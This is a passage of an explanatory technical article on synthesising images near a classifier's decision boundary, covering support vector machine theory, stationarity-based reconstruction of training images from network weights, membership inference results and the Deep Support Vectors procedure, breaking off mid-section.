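# Synthesising images near a neural network's decision boundary to see what it has learned

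## Support vectors, margins and decision boundaries

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, deer or ship. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets using labelled example pictures. The weights determine what the classifier does, but nobody can read them like a rule, so researchers have looked for ways to turn the information stored in them back into pictures. One family of methods synthesises images near the classifier's decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another in the space of all possible images.

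The best-known methods start from random noise and alter it step by step until it meets conditions from the theory of the support vector machine, an older classifier in which a few training examples determine the decision boundary. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) used such conditions to recover training images from the weights of fairly small networks. *Deep Support Vectors* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to larger networks and to generating images that need not copy any training image. Both methods rest on a few definitions that are easy to confuse, and on four equations that a reader can check by hand using two points in a plane.

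### From pixels to probabilities

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. If z_c(x) is the logit of class c for picture x, the predicted class is the one with the largest z_c(x).

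Logits can be of any size and either sign. A formula named softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for deer and 0 for ship. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

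Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on each example, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. In terms of logits it is

L = log Σ_c exp(z_c) − z_y

The loss is 0.41 if the picture is a cat and 2.41 if it is a ship. Its first term is a smooth approximation of the largest logit, so the loss falls as the correct logit increases relative to the others. Lee and colleagues use this fact to extend the support vector machine's conditions to deep networks.

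Entropy needs no correct answer. It measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives log 3, or about 1.10. The cat picture above has an entropy of 0.83. High entropy is a natural sign of uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that an image lies close to the decision boundary. This inference is sound for two classes and one fixed network, because entropy then rises exactly as the gap between the two logits shrinks. It is less reliable with more classes. Logits of 10, 10 and 0 tie for first place, yet their entropy is about 0.69, lower than that of the cat picture, where one class clearly leads. Multiplying the cat picture's logits by ten also reduces the entropy almost to zero without changing the ranking.

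### The boundary and the margin

A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one per class. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs that give both the same score. With three or more classes, it is useful to also require that no other class scores higher, since a tie for second place doesn't affect the classifier's answer. From here on, "decision boundary" means the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal.

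The margin of an input is how far the score of its correct class exceeds the best rival score:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max_{c≠y} z_c(x)

The cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 has a margin of 1. A wrongly classified picture has a negative margin, and a picture on the boundary has a margin of zero.

The margin here is a difference between outputs, though the literature also uses the word for a distance between pictures. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call the output gap the "logit margin" and keep "margin" for the distance from an input to the nearest point of the boundary. They warn that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance. For example, with a one-dimensional input and the boundary at zero, the gap between the two scores might grow by 10 per unit on the right and by 1 per unit on the left. An input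 at 0.5 then has a logit margin of 5, while an input at −3 has a logit margin of only 3, although it is six times as far from the boundary.

For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so dividing the margin by it gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) describes the exact distance as intractable for deep networks and instead approximates it by treating the network as linear around the input.

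Training points "on the margin" are those with the smallest margin in the training set. If the classifier classifies every training point correctly, that margin is positive, so none of these points is on the decision boundary.

### The linear support vector machine

The simplest setting has two classes, which it is convenient to label +1 and −1, and a classifier with a single output

f(x) = w·x + b

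A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input number, w·x is the sum of each weight times its input, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier outputs +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. We can think of f as the logit of the positive class minus the logit of the negative class, in which case y·f(x) is the margin of a point with label y. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line in the plane and a flat surface (a hyperplane) in higher dimensions.

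If some hyperplane separates the two classes, as a rule infinitely many do. The support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, write this as a problem of minimising w·w. The step from strip to formula goes as follows. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so one is free to fix the scale, and the convention is to make the smallest margin in the training set equal to 1. The nearest points on either side are then at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide. (This width is what Burges, in his tutorial on the subject, means by "margin".) The widest strip therefore belongs to the shortest w that still gives every training point a margin of at least 1:

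minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i

The standard way to handle such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier λ_i, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the solution. A solution must then meet four conditions, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions.

1. Stationarity: w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, together with Σ_i λ_i y_i = 0. The weights must be a weighted sum of the training points, positive examples added and negative ones subtracted, and the two classes must carry equal total weight. The second equation comes from the bias.
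2. Primal feasibility: y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i. Each training point must be on its correct side, with a margin of at least 1.
3. Dual feasibility: λ_i ≥ 0 for every i. A constraint may push the boundary away from its point and may never pull the boundary towards it.
4. Complementary slackness: λ_i (y_i(w·x_i + b) − 1) = 0 for every i. A point whose margin is larger than 1 must have a multiplier of zero, so only points exactly on the margin can contribute to w.

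For many optimisation problems, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Burges explains that they are also sufficient for support vector machines because the problem is convex (it has no false minima), so solving it is equivalent to solving the four conditions.

### Two points, worked by hand

With a positive training point at (2,0) and a negative one at (0,0), the candidate classifier is f(x) = x₁ − 1, where w = (1,0), b = −1 and both multipliers are ½.

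Stationarity holds because ½·(2,0) − ½·(0,0) = (1,0), which is w, and ½ − ½ = 0. Primal feasibility holds because f(2,0) = 1 and f(0,0) = −1, so both points have a margin of exactly 1. Dual feasibility holds because both multipliers are positive, and complementary slackness holds because ½·(1 − 1) = 0 for each point. The classifier is therefore the support vector machine for these data. Its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, halfway between the points, and the strip is 2 wide, the widest that fits between them.

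The classifier w = (1,1), b = −1 also gives both points a margin of 1, but its boundary is a slanted line only 0.71 from each of them. It violates stationarity, which requires w to be a weighted sum of (2,0) and (0,0), because every such sum has zero as its second component. Doubling the correct classifier to w = (2,0), b = −2 keeps the right boundary but raises both margins to 2. Complementary slackness then forces both multipliers to zero, so stationarity would require w to be zero, contradicting w = (2,0).

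Both training points here are support vectors, and neither is on the decision boundary. A point on the boundary, such as (1,0), has f = 0, which violates primal feasibility. Complementary slackness would require λ·(0 − 1) = 0, so its multiplier could only be zero. Applying softmax to the two-class scores gives a support vector a probability of 0.73 for its own class, compared with 0.5 for a point on the boundary.

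Papers on this subject sometimes confuse the margin with the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues write that complementary slackness puts support vectors on the decision boundary, although the same passage correctly requires a synthetic support vector to have an output of 1 or −1. The error is harmless for a linear machine, but it matters more in a deep network, where the distance between a synthesised image and the boundary has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the name "support vector".

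Lee and colleagues also differ from Burges in treating the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. The stationarity condition must then reproduce b as well as the other weights. In the example this gives multipliers of ½ for the positive point and 3/2 for the negative one, since ½·(2,0,1) − 3/2·(0,0,1) = (1,0,−1). The classifier is the same, but one point now seems three times as important as the other. This is a reason to be careful about using multipliers to measure how much an example matters.

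### Why support vectors account for a linear classifier

If we add three training points to the example, positive ones at (4,1) and (2,4) and a negative one at (−1,2), their margins are 3, 1 and 2. The old w and b still meet all four conditions if the new points have multipliers of zero, so the classifier does not change. The point at (2,4) can have a multiplier of zero even though it is on the margin, because complementary slackness allows a positive multiplier there but does not require one. Deleting the three points and training again on the original two gives w = (1,0), b = −1, as before.

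The same argument applies to any training set. Points with a multiplier of zero add nothing to the stationarity sum, so if they are discarded, all the conditions still hold for the remaining points. Since the conditions are sufficient and the best hyperplane is unique, retraining must return the same classifier. Burges adds that the points with a multiplier of zero can also be moved, as long as they stay out of the strip. Moving a support vector can change the boundary. For example, shifting the positive point from (2,0) to (1.5,0) moves the boundary from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 0.75.

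Substituting the stationarity sum into f shows what the classifier does with a new input:

f(x) = Σ_i λ_i y_i (x_i·x) + b

A support vector machine takes the dot product of the input with each support vector, adds up the results weighted by their multipliers and signs, and shifts the total by a constant b. The support vectors and their multipliers therefore completely describe the decision rule through examples. Cortes and Vapnik report that as few as 3% of the training points can be support vectors on real problems, even when the machine first maps its inputs into a billion-dimensional space. They also cite an earlier result that if the widest-strip hyperplane separates the training data without error, the expected error on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points.

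### The hope for deep networks

A linear classifier's weight vector w can be viewed as a picture because it has one entry per pixel and is a weighted sum of training images. A deep network has many layers of weights, and its output is not a dot product of the input with any one image, so its weights don't correspond as directly to a picture.

Theory nevertheless gives a reason to expect a similar stationarity condition in neural networks. Haim and colleagues build on a theorem about networks that learn two classes with the cross-entropy loss. Under some technical assumptions, training drives the weights towards a direction that meets the same four conditions, with the gradient of the network's output at each training image replacing the image. If this holds even approximately, the weights contain information about the training images on the margin, and someone with the weights but no training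 data could try to reconstruct those images.

Lee and colleagues hope to explain the classifier as well as produce a reconstruction. For example, if a classifier's support vectors for "deer" all have prominent antlers, one can predict before any test that it will do badly on photographs from winter, when deer have shed them. A support vector machine allows such predictions because its support vectors can be inspected. Lee and colleagues' Deep Support Vectors attempt to make this possible for a neural network, either by selecting images from the training set or by synthesising them from the weights alone.

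Two guarantees of the linear case no longer hold. The problem is not convex, so a classifier can meet the four conditions without being the best possible one. The images also may not be unique, because other sets of points can satisfy the same conditions for the same weights, as *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves for a class of two-layer networks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they describe the equivalence between their images and true support vectors intuitively and have not derived it rigorously.

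## The stationarity condition: how a network's weights constrain its training images

The KKT conditions describe the solution of a particular optimisation problem, which people don't set out to solve when they train a neural network. Training reduces the loss step by step until the budget runs out. The theorem behind the reconstruction of training images connects the two by describing what the weights approach if training continues long after the network has classified every training image correctly.

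### The theorem

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved most of it, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, closed a gap the following year. The simplest case is a network with a single output Φ(θ; x), a raw score for picture x whose sign gives the predicted class, where θ is the list of all the network's weights. In the version that Haim and colleagues rely on, a homogeneous ReLU network learns two classes by gradient flow on the logistic loss. If the loss at some moment falls low enough to ensure that every training image is on its correct side, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem:

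minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training image i

This is the support vector machine's problem with a deep network in place of w·x + b. Most of the other terms are new.

A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a ReLU network applies it between layers. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, because each layer contributes one factor of c. In a three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies every score by eight, so no image changes class. The network stays homogeneous if the first layer has a bias, since c·w·x + c·b is c times the original. With a bias in the second layer, the output no longer scales by one common factor, because the incoming signal already has a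 factor of c and the layer's weights raise it to c², while the bias has only c.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the weights slide continuously downhill. The logistic loss is the two-class form of the cross-entropy, log(1 + e^−q) for an image with margin q = y·Φ(θ; x). An image exactly on the decision boundary has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so a total loss below log 2 leaves no image on the wrong side. Lyu and Li use this threshold. (Haim and colleagues give it as 1, which is correct for the related loss e^−q and slightly too lenient for the logistic loss.)

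The weights converge only in direction. Once every image is on its correct side, scaling up all the weights reduces the loss further, so their length ‖θ‖ grows without limit while their direction θ/‖θ‖ settles. Lyu and Li proved that any direction to which training keeps returning is the direction of a KKT point, but they could not rule out that the direction keeps changing forever, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge in networks built from the usual layers.

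Lyu and Li add that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends at a KKT point whose margin is not the largest possible.

### Why the least confident images dominate

The logistic loss determines how strongly each image pulls on the weights. Differentiating it shows that gradient flow moves the weights by

Σ_i [1/(1 + e^(q_i))] · y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

The gradient ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i) lists how much the score of image i would change if each weight increased slightly. The factor in front of it shrinks exponentially with the margin. For images with margins of 5 and 10, the factors are 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the less confident image is weighted about 150 times as heavily. If the weights then grow until the margins double to 10 and 20, the ratio rises to about 22,000. Because the network is homogeneous, scaling up the weights multiplies all margins by the same number, so the gaps between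 them widen and the more confident images contribute less and less to the sum. An image whose margin falls behind the others immediately regains influence, and training raises its margin again, so several images can remain tied for the smallest margin.

By this stage the weights are so long that their starting values hardly matter, and they consist almost entirely of accumulated updates. If their direction has settled, the updates must point the same way as the weights, because otherwise they would keep turning them. The weights are therefore proportional to a sum of gradients from the images on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky prove this alignment of weights and updates under an extra smoothness condition. Written out, it is the stationarity condition:

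θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

A network with two weights shows both the stationarity condition and how slowly training approaches it. Let Φ = a·ReLU(b·x), with one training input x = 2 labelled +1. The shortest weights that give this input a score of 1 are a = b = 0.71. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax) = (1.41, 1.41), so stationarity holds with a multiplier of ½. Training should therefore bring the ratio a/b closer to 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, which makes the progress easy to calculate. If training starts from a = 2 and b = 1, a is still 24% larger than b when the loss reaches one millionth, at a = 2.93 and b = 2.36. If it starts from 0.2 and 0.1, the difference at the same loss is only 0.2%, so small starting weights bring the network much closer to the KKT point.

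Real networks also approach the limit slowly. Lyu and Li show that the length of an L-layer network's weights grows like the L-th root of the logarithm of training time, so training a three-layer network for ten million units of time instead of one million lengthens the weights by about 5%. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ordinary training kept increasing the margin relative to the length of the weights, but slowly. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell made this relative margin grow much faster. The loss in that run fell below 10^−800, far smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Networks used in practice stop training well short of the limit.

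### Turning the condition into a search for images

Stationarity gives one equation per weight. Someone training a network knows the images and is looking for the weights. Haim and colleagues turned the problem round: they held the weights fixed and treated the images and their multipliers as the unknowns. They minimise

α₁ ‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)‖² + α₂ Σ_i max(−λ_i, 0) + α₃ L_prior

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of gradients is from the actual weights. The second penalises negative multipliers, which dual feasibility forbids. The third is a very weak image prior that penalises only pixel values outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. The three α's set the balance between the terms.

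The search starts from random noise. The attacker does not know how many training images there were, so the method uses at least twice as many candidates as the likely number, half with each label. This covers any split between the classes, and surplus candidates can receive a multiplier of zero or duplicate another candidate. An optimiser adjusts all pixels and multipliers together for 100,000 steps. The loss already contains the slope of the ReLU, a step function that has no useful gradient, so Haim and colleagues replace that slope with a smooth curve when they compute gradients and leave the network's outputs unchanged.

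The attack leaves out primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both contain the number 1, the size of the smallest margin at the KKT point. The theorem fixes only the direction of the weights, so the trained network has some other smallest margin, which the attacker does not know. Stationarity and dual feasibility still hold when the weights of a homogeneous network are scaled up, because this multiplies every λ by the same positive factor.

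Dropping two conditions loses information, as the two-weight network shows. If training has brought both weights to 3, stationarity reduces to λx = 1. An input of 2 with a multiplier of ½ satisfies this, and so does an input of 4 with a multiplier of ¼. Knowing that the smallest margin is 18 would single out x = 2.

### What the search recovered

Haim and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer network with 1,000 units per hidden layer, trained on 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. They started with 100 random candidates, then deleted near-duplicates and candidates with small multipliers. The rest matched all 20 training points, with some noise. For comparison, they used model inversion, which applies activation maximisation to the output, pushing single inputs towards the highest or lowest score. It recovered 7 of the 20 points, those at a local peak or trough of the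 output.

The image experiments used networks trained on 500 pictures each, from CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles) and MNIST (odd against even digits). The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with biases only in the first layer. Training started from unusually small first-layer weights and used all 500 images at every step for a million steps. The networks correctly classified all their training images, 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 images and 88.0% of new MNIST images. The reconstruction then ran 100 times with different settings, and each run took about half an hour and produced 1,000 candidates.

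Many of the best results are recognisably training images with some noise added. Haim and colleagues scored them with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Scores above about 0.4 occurred for training images on the margin but not for those far from it, as complementary slackness predicts. Model inversion on the same networks gave blurry averages of each class. The first layer's weights, displayed as pictures, resembled at most three or four training images, whereas the search recovered dozens.

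For each training image, Haim and colleagues find the closest of the 100,000 candidates, average it with those nearly as close, and measure how similar the result is to the training image. This is a fair way to test whether the weights contain an image, but an attacker without the training set would need another way to pick out the good candidates. The share of recovered images is also modest. In a later study with nearly the same set-up, *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) counted 40 good reconstructions out of 500, using a similarity threshold of 0.4. They chose the threshold by eye and note that it misses some reconstructions that people would accept.

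Haim and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the theorem's conditions. It still worked when the hidden layers had biases, when training used batches of 50 images, and when training stopped after 10,000 steps, although in the last case the MNIST network had not fitted all its training images. Starting training from weights of the usual size made the reconstructions much worse, even with only 10 or 50 training images. More training images also made reconstruction harder. The search did not succeed on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The theorem does apply to these networks if they have no biases after the first layer.

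### Counting equations and unknowns

Haim and colleagues argue informally that weights might contain enough information to recover images because a large network has more weights than its training set has pixel values. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 4.07 million weights, each of which gives one equation. A search for 1,000 images has about 3.07 million unknown pixel values, plus 1,000 unknown multipliers.

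This surplus of equations makes recovery plausible but does not guarantee it. If the equations were linear, it would usually leave at most one solution, but they are not linear, and many may repeat the same information. Haim and colleagues say it is not entirely clear why their search finds real training images.

Comparing the number of weights with the number of pixel values also doesn't predict how well the search works. Buzaglo and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 units in each hidden layer on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The network had about 132 million weights for 15 million pixel values, a much larger surplus. Most training images were on or close to the margin, yet only a few dozen of the 5,000 reconstructions scored above 0.4.

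Large-scale image classifiers have no surplus of weights over training pixel values. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has about 25.6 million weights, which equals the number of pixel values in roughly 170 colour images at its usual resolution of 224 by 224. People commonly train it on more than a million images.

### More than two classes

Lyu and Li extend the theorem to any number of classes. The correct class must then beat every rival by at least 1, so each image has one constraint and one multiplier for each rival class. Buzaglo and colleagues first put all these multipliers into the reconstruction loss, and the search failed. They then kept only the closest rival, because an image is usually tied at the smallest margin with a single class:

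θ = Σ_i λ_i ∇_θ [ z_y(x_i) − max_{c≠y} z_c(x_i) ]

The bracket is the image's margin, measured in logits. With ten classes, this form needs one multiplier per image instead of nine, and the search succeeded. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes gave 101 good reconstructions, compared with 40 for two classes. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that dividing the images into more classes places more of them on the margin. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly, so the search recovered many training images from a poor classifier.

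### The second route: weight decay

Buzaglo and colleagues also derived a stationarity condition that does not need the theorem. Most people train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Writing ℓ_i for the loss on image i, n for the number of images and ω for the strength of the penalty, training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i + (ω/2)‖θ‖²

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so (1/n) Σ_i ∇_θ ℓ_i + ωθ = 0, and therefore

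θ = −(1/(ωn)) Σ_i ∇_θ ℓ_i

The weights are again a weighted sum of gradients, this time of the loss, and all images share one multiplier. With a weight decay of 0.005 and 50,000 training images, ωn is 250 and the multiplier is 1/250, or 0.004. Nothing in the derivation depends on homogeneity, on two classes or on a particular loss function, and the network need not classify every training image correctly. Training only has to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, with the same decay on every weight. (Buzaglo and colleagues add up the losses where this formula averages them, so n does not appear in their version and their decay values are not directly comparable.)

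The shared multiplier does not mean that all images matter equally, because the loss gradient itself is small for images that the network classifies confidently. For the logistic loss, the chain rule turns the formula back into the earlier stationarity condition with

λ_i = (1/(ωn)) · 1/(1 + e^(q_i))

With the numbers above, λ is 0.002 for an image on the decision boundary and 0.000027 for an image with a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Complementary slackness holds only in a softened form, because every image contributes something, but the contribution falls quickly as the margin grows.

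In experiments, weight decay removed the need for small starting weights. For some decay strengths, it also produced more good reconstructions than small starting weights had, apparently because it placed more images on the margin. It allowed Buzaglo and colleagues to reconstruct images from a very simple convolutional network with one convolutional layer of 32 small filters followed by two ordinary layers. They found that larger filters made reconstruction worse and that the search recovered nothing at some intermediate sizes, but they could not explain why.

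Buzaglo and colleagues tested the method across a range of network widths and training-set sizes. It recovered all the images from quite narrow networks trained on 10 images, but at most 8% from the widest networks, with 1,000 units per layer, when the training set had 500. They list as limits that their networks have only a few layers and no skip connections, and that they trained them for very long on small datasets without augmentation.

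### What a standard ResNet-50 breaks

A typical ResNet-50 violates several of the theorem's conditions at once:

- Skip connections add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. When all weights grow by a factor c, the signal through the layers gains extra factors of c that the signal on the shortcut does not, so the network is not homogeneous.
- Biases beyond the first layer break homogeneity too. Lyu and Li leave networks with biases as an open problem.
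- Training uses mini-batches, random subsets of the data, and steps of finite size. Lyu and Li's result for finite steps covers only smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.
- Augmentation changes the images at random during training, for instance by cropping or mirroring them. Any stationarity condition then applies to the altered copies, and the network may never have received the original picture.

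Experiments suggest that some of these violations have little effect. Ji and Telgarsky trained a DenseNet, which has skip connections and biases, on CIFAR-10, and its margins, divided by the growth of the weights, still settled. Lyu and Li found that a convolutional network's margin kept increasing in the same way with or without biases.

The weight-decay derivation applies to networks with skip connections and biases because it requires only that the gradient be zero. Training with mini-batches makes the gradient fluctuate around zero, and with data augmentation the sum must include all the augmented copies of the training images.

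Batch normalisation is a more serious difficulty. ResNet-50 uses it after its convolutional layers to give each layer's output a standard mean and spread, so doubling the weights of such a layer during training leaves the result practically unchanged. The gradient of the loss then has no component along those weights. The penalty always pulls them towards zero, and the gradient cannot provide the opposing pull needed at a true minimum. For these weights the formula is at best a rough approximation, and experiments are needed to measure its error.

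### Networks with built-in symmetries

Some networks are built to give the same output for an image and for its mirrored or rotated copies. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) found that the reconstruction method does badly on these networks. It tends to produce something close to the average of an image's symmetric copies, such as a digit superimposed on its mirror image.

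They prove a fact that helps explain this. The reconstruction loss is the same for an image and its mirror image, so a gradient step preserves any symmetry the candidate already has. Once a candidate is its own mirror image, gradient descent cannot make its two halves differ again. They do not claim to fully explain why candidates become symmetric in the first place.

They tried two remedies. The first mixes the asymmetric part of an earlier candidate back into the current one. The second generates the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, whose structure favours natural-looking images. On 50 MNIST digits with mirror symmetry, the second remedy reduced the average dissimilarity from 0.464 to 0.285, where lower is better. They report no such result for CIFAR-10. The first remedy did not help on that dataset, where dissimilarity rose from 0.346 to 0.369 with 50 images and stayed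 practically the same with 100. Ordinary classifiers trained on mirrored copies also learn to treat an image and its reflection nearly alike, so they may have a milder form of the same problem.

### Testing the condition on a full-size network

Nobody in this line of work has reconstructed images from a large classifier trained on a large dataset. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) note that all these reconstruction attacks work only for datasets of up to a few thousand images and mostly for simple, fully connected networks. The attacks include a 2024 extension to transfer learning, which adapts an existing network to a new task.

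For larger networks, they try the easier task of picking out the training images from a pool of real images. Since the images are fixed, their gradients are known, and stationarity becomes a set of linear equations with one unknown multiplier per image. Images that need a large multiplier are probably training images.

The main test uses ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with its skip connections. The network is trained on 25,000 images with mini-batches, augmentation and a weight decay of 0.0001. The pool contains the training images and 55,000 others. The attack solves the equations separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights and combines the multipliers into one score per image, with small adjustments that favour images with small margins. The table gives the percentage of training images that the attack identifies before it wrongly flags any other image. LiRA, the rival method,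 trains hundreds of comparison networks and checks whether the loss on an image is typical of networks trained on it.

| Network and data | What the attacker knows | ImpMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | weights and image pool | 1.41% | 0.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | weights and image pool | 5.26% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | weights and image pool | 2.47% | 0.66% |
| ResNet-50 | weights and image pool | 0.78% | 0.26% |
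| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | also the training recipe, data source and share of training images | 2.28% | 5.03% |

LiRA is clearly better when full information about the training is available. Otherwise, the attack based on the stationarity condition finds more training images, even though the networks violate most of the theorem's conditions. The adjustments for small margins explain little of this, since they raise the result on CIFAR-10 only from 1.23% to 1.41%. The attack also works slightly better on networks trained without weight decay (1.62%). The derivation by Buzaglo and colleagues does not apply to these networks, and the theorem does not cover their skip connections.

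On CIFAR-10, 1.41% is only about 350 of the 25,000 training images. Over the whole pool, the score ranks training images above the others about as well as LiRA does, and no better than a ranking by smallest loss gradient does. The multipliers therefore carry information about a small group of influential images but little about the rest.

Golbari and colleagues also plotted the multipliers against the margin. As expected, the images with large multipliers were mostly training images with small margins. But most of the images even closer to the decision boundary were ones the network had never trained on. Training pushes the images it uses away from the boundary, leaving space where difficult new images can lie.

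## From noise to image: the Deep Support Vectors procedure

The reconstruction attacks stay close to the theorem and try to recover particular training pictures, which has confined them to small networks. Lee and colleagues drop both constraints. They look for a small set of images, called Deep Support Vectors (DSVs), that could account for the weights of an ordinary classifier, whether or not any of them copies a training picture. The largest classifier they use is a ResNet-50.

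### The DeepKKT conditions

The method uses four conditions, which Lee and colleagues call DeepKKT. Let θ be the network's weights and ℓ(x, y) its cross-entropy loss on image x with label y. For candidate images x_i with labels y_i and multipliers λ_i, the conditions are:

1. Stationarity: θ = −Σ_i λ_i ∇_θ ℓ(x_i, y_i).
2. Primal feasibility: the network assigns every x_i to class y_i.
3. Dual feasibility: λ_i ≥ 0 for every i.
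4. Manifold: every x_i lies on the data manifold, the thin part of image space that holds pictures like the training data.

Lee and colleagues derive the stationarity condition by analogy with the linear support vector machine, where y_i x_i is the gradient of a point's margin with respect to the weights. They replace y_i x_i with the gradient of minus the cross-entropy loss, which is a smooth stand-in for the margin. The resulting condition has the same form as the one Buzaglo and colleagues derived from weight decay. However, that derivation requires a sum over all training images with one shared multiplier, whereas a set of DSVs may hold a single image per class, each with its own multiplier, so a few images take the place of thousands in the sum.

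Primal feasibility is a weaker condition here than in a support vector machine. Lee and colleagues begin with a version in which the correct class's logit must exceed every other logit by at least a set amount ε, but their final condition requires only that the network classify the image correctly, so an image with a margin of 0.001 passes.

Lee and colleagues leave out complementary slackness because they consider it ambiguous and computationally demanding. They argue that DSVs satisfy it anyway, since the entropy of the candidates rises during the search. Computational demand is a weak reason if the condition concerns the margin, as it does in a support vector machine, because one forward pass gives the logits and therefore the margin. Haim and colleagues had a better reason to drop the condition, since they did not know the smallest margin in the training set.

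### The search and its stationarity loss

A run begins with a list of target labels, such as one for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Each candidate image starts as Gaussian noise, with every pixel value drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and is given a starting multiplier. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser changes the pixels and multipliers together to reduce a sum of losses. The search can also start from real pictures, as Lee and colleagues did when they used DSVs to train new networks. In the tests that allowed no training images, they started from pictures in other datasets to make the results more varied.

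The first loss measures how far the candidates are from meeting the stationarity condition:

L_stat = D(θ, −Σ_i λ_i ∇_θ ℓ(x_i, y_i))

D is the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all weights. Lee and colleagues chose it to reduce the influence of outliers.

With two classes, each candidate's loss gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), as in ordinary training, where m is the candidate's margin. This factor is almost zero for images that the network correctly classifies with high confidence, 0.5 on the decision boundary, and 0.993 at a margin of −5, where the network confidently chooses the wrong class. Because the gradients of a few candidates must add up to the whole weight vector, their contributions must be large. A contribution can be large because the candidate has a large multiplier, or because the network classifies the image wrongly or with little confidence. The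 stationarity loss therefore tends to push candidates towards the boundary and, if nothing stops them, across it.

The loss also pushes each candidate in proportion to its multiplier, because λ_i multiplies everything in the sum that depends on x_i. This term does not push a candidate whose multiplier is zero.

### The primal loss and the rule for multipliers

The second loss keeps candidates in the right class. For each candidate it is

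L_i = 0 if the network assigns x_i to y_i, and ℓ(x_i, y_i) otherwise

and L_primal is the average of the L_i. Lee and colleagues model it on the hinge loss of the support vector machine, max(0, 1 − m), which is also zero for points that are safely on the right side. The two losses switch off at different places. At a margin of 0.2, the hinge loss is still 0.8 and continues to push the point away from the boundary, while the primal loss is already zero.

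Lee and colleagues write that this rule implicitly enforces complementary slackness. The rule does remove one reason for a candidate to move far from the boundary, since further confidence doesn't reduce the primal loss. But the primal loss is zero whether a candidate's margin is 0.1 or 20, so any pull towards the boundary has to come from the stationarity loss. Together, the two losses could hold candidates close to the boundary, with the stationarity loss pushing them towards it and the primal loss pushing them back whenever they cross. Only measurements can show whether this happens in a deep network.

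The algorithm enforces dual feasibility by deleting any candidate whose multiplier falls below zero, rather than by adding a loss term. Haim and colleagues instead used a penalty, which allows a negative multiplier to recover. Deletion is permanent, so a run with one candidate per class can lose a class.

### Augmentations and image priors

Many images that look like noise to a person could satisfy the other conditions, and the manifold condition is meant to exclude them. Nobody has a formula for the data manifold, so Lee and colleagues approximate it in two ways.

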